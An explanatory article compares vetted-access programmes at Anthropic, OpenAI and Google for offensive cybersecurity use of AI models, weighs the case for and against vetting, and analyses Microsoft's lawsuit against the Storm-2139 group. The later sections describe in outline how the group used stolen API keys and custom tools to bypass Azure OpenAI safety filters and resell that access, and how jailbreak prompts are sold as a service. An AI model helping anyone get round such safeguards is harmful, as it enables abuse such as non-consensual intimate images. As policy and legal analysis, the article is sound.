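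Since October 2026, Anthropic's programme has had three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Red Team Access adds penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. By default, Red Team Access is limited to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25.

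Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so customers in the highest tier still face the usual blocks on biology. Anthropic warns that even permitted security work may sometimes be refused or blocked. It also requires customers to let it keep their data to look for misuse, though organisations with an existing exemption for its Claude Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without data retention. Anthropic restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock service because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated flags.

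OpenAI's Daybreak programme, also called Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code and sorting vulnerability reports, and Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only Red reduces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Red customers can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialist security model, but need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates as Critical for cybersecurity risk.

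Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business identity check followed by OpenAI's own review. After approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. The guide suggests sending a test request to confirm access, but warns that a refusal does not prove that access is missing. The cause may be a setup mistake, or OpenAI may refuse that request even from approved customers.

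Google announced its Fairwind Program on 2 September (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). The program gives early access to security models, starting with governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms, and had more than 650 partners at launch. On 30 September, Google presented Gemini 4 Argon, a new model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). It went first to selected defenders through Fairwind (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*).

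Despite that headline, the access probably still has some guardrails. In *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, Zorz (2026) describes it more narrowly as access without cyber guardrails. This fits the name in Google Cloud's documentation, "Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive)", which presumably refers to the same version.

According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or sell it. Partners can use the models in defence or academic research for reverse engineering, malware analysis and authorised attack simulations.

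After approval, some of Google's customers get less human oversight than Anthropic's do. Google Cloud exempts customers with a Master Agreement from human review of the permissive model's logs, so for them it relies more on checks before approval and on automated analysis.

### The case for vetting

The strongest evidence for vetting is what the models can do without safeguards. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, with no human help. The network was hardened and had no planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so a criminal with the same access would not need much money.

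The institute had turned the safeguards off, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. A well-defended company might therefore hold out better. The test also did not measure how well vetting keeps such a model away from attackers. But it does suggest that a provider that removed the safeguards for everyone would make a serious means of attack widely available.

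Defenders can use the same ability to look for weaknesses in their own networks before somebody else does. Flynn argues that early access gives them time to fix their systems before attackers have comparable tools. A provider that vets users can offer early access to a hospital's security team while keeping the normal safeguards for people it hasn't vetted.

Vetting will not stop all misuse, and OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its identity and use checks to do so. It describes them as working together with its other safeguards. An employee of an approved firm could abuse the access, or a criminal could pass the checks with a convincing company. The checks make misuse harder and give investigators a name to start from.

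### The case against vetting

Some people with a legitimate need can't qualify. For example, a penetration tester who started a one-person firm six months ago may have no accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. Without such proof, a small firm can get Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. The tester could get Defense Access as an individual, but exploit development requires Red Team Access.

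OpenAI says individuals cannot apply for its Red tier, and approved firms may not use Daybreak to provide "externally offered security services". This rules out the usual work of a penetration testing firm, although OpenAI directs firms with external work to a separate partner programme. Anthropic also requires further approval for client work. Under its managed service option, the firm's staff must operate the model themselves and give the client only finished results.

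Security controls can be another obstacle. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks, uses devices it controls and restricts outgoing network traffic, among other measures. These precautions are reasonable for a bank but could be a heavy burden for a charity with two technicians.

Delays in approval matter because attackers can act while an application is pending. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but in early December it said Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target time. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which helps with incident response but not with a penetration test scheduled for the following week.

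Providers also keep a lot of discretion. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which may be easier for a well-known company to show than for a small clinic. Even with a signed contract in place, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

In October 2026, Anthropic listed some reasons it might refuse an organisation, including the organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A hospital could thus be refused because of its country's legal environment, which it can't change. By early December, the page no longer included the list, but it gave much more detail about the evidence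 applicants should prepare.

Providers could reduce several of these problems without dropping the checks. They could publish how many applications they refuse and why, accept a recommendation from a national security agency in place of corporate paperwork, and offer an appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but it may well reject a new application with the same evidence.

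Vetting also creates accounts worth stealing. This probably explains some of the stricter requirements, such as OpenAI's physical security keys and Anthropic's rule barring Defense Access customers from using long-lived API keys from 15 December 2026. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the provider, much as a password does. Stolen API keys are central to the lawsuit Microsoft brought in 2024.

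### Microsoft's Storm-2139 case

In December 2024, Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It filed the complaint under seal, and the court unsealed it in mid-January 2025, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin.

The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that members then guessed at who the unnamed defendants were, on channels Microsoft was watching, and some turned on one another. Others posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, who also received emails from suspected members blaming other members. Microsoft presents this reaction as a sign of deterrence. The seizure clearly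 disrupted the group, but a few weeks of angry messages aren't enough to tell whether its members stopped or moved elsewhere.

On 27 February 2025, Microsoft filed an amended complaint that named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft tracks the group as Storm-2139 and divides it into three roles:

- Creators developed the tools.
- Providers modified the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price.
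- Users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft calls the four named defendants the primary developers, but its diagram puts three of them among the providers. The complaint avoids the distinction by grouping creators and providers as "Infrastructure Provider Defendants".

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used stolen customer keys and custom software to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models. They then allegedly bypassed its safety measures and produced thousands of harmful images with DALL·E, an image generator. According to Microsoft's public account, members of the group collected exposed keys from public sources and resold access with instructions for making forbidden images.

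Microsoft also identified one suspected tool maker in Illinois. It dropped its civil claims against that person in case criminal proceedings followed, but kept the right to bring them again. It said it was preparing to refer the matter to police and prosecutors in the United States and other countries.

### The legal claims

Microsoft's main claims rest on three federal laws, which deal with different parts of the alleged scheme.

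| Law | What it forbids, in outline | The allegation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting into computers without authorisation | Using stolen keys to enter Microsoft's service |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, section 1201 | Getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or supplying tools to do so | Bypassing the controls on access to Microsoft's software |
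| Lanham Act, the federal trademark law | Misleading people about who made or approved a product, and some other misuse of marks | Misrepresenting where a product came from |

The computer fraud claim is the most straightforward, since someone who enters a service with another customer's stolen key has a weak argument that the owner authorized the access. The less obvious trademark claim is for false designation of origin, according to Akin, and the complaint stresses how well known the Microsoft and Azure names are.

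The copyright claim comes closest to covering jailbreaks in the usual sense, because a safety filter is also a technical measure. But section 1201 concerns measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as a login check on Microsoft's software. A filter that blocks a forbidden image mainly controls what the software produces, so a court could accept the claim about stolen keys without deciding whether bypassing a filter violates copyright law.

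Microsoft added claims under the federal racketeering law, based on wire fraud and the misuse of access credentials. It also brought two claims under Virginia law, for interfering with its property and its contracts. It asked for damages and court orders to stop the conduct.

Akin's March 2025 summary reports no ruling on whether the allegations are true. The early orders don't decide this, because a court can grant them to prevent harm before it has heard the full case.

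### Why the case says little about people who only type prompts

In its complaint, Microsoft accuses even the end users of breaking in. It describes seven of them, four of whom allegedly made intimate images of celebrities without consent. The other three did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms. Microsoft sued them too, for using the stolen access, so its case against them does not depend on their prompts being harmful.

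Someone who pastes a jailbreak system prompt into a console from their own account has a valid key, uses the provider's normal software and resells nothing. They may well be breaking their contract, and would likely get a warning or a ban. Breach of contract is the claim that would fit such a user most naturally, but neither Akin's list of claims nor the complaint's opening summary includes it. The user could still break the law through what they make, such as an intimate image of a real person where that is illegal, but the liability would come from the image.

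Someone who sells only the text of a jailbreak prompt, for customers to try on their own accounts, does much less than Microsoft alleges against Storm-2139. But in 2023, Shen and colleagues found people offering a jailbreak prompt and a model together as a service. If such a seller uses stolen keys to access the model, the arrangement looks a lot like the one in Microsoft's complaint, and a customer who knows about the keys could end up in the same position as the three users with the harmless prompts.
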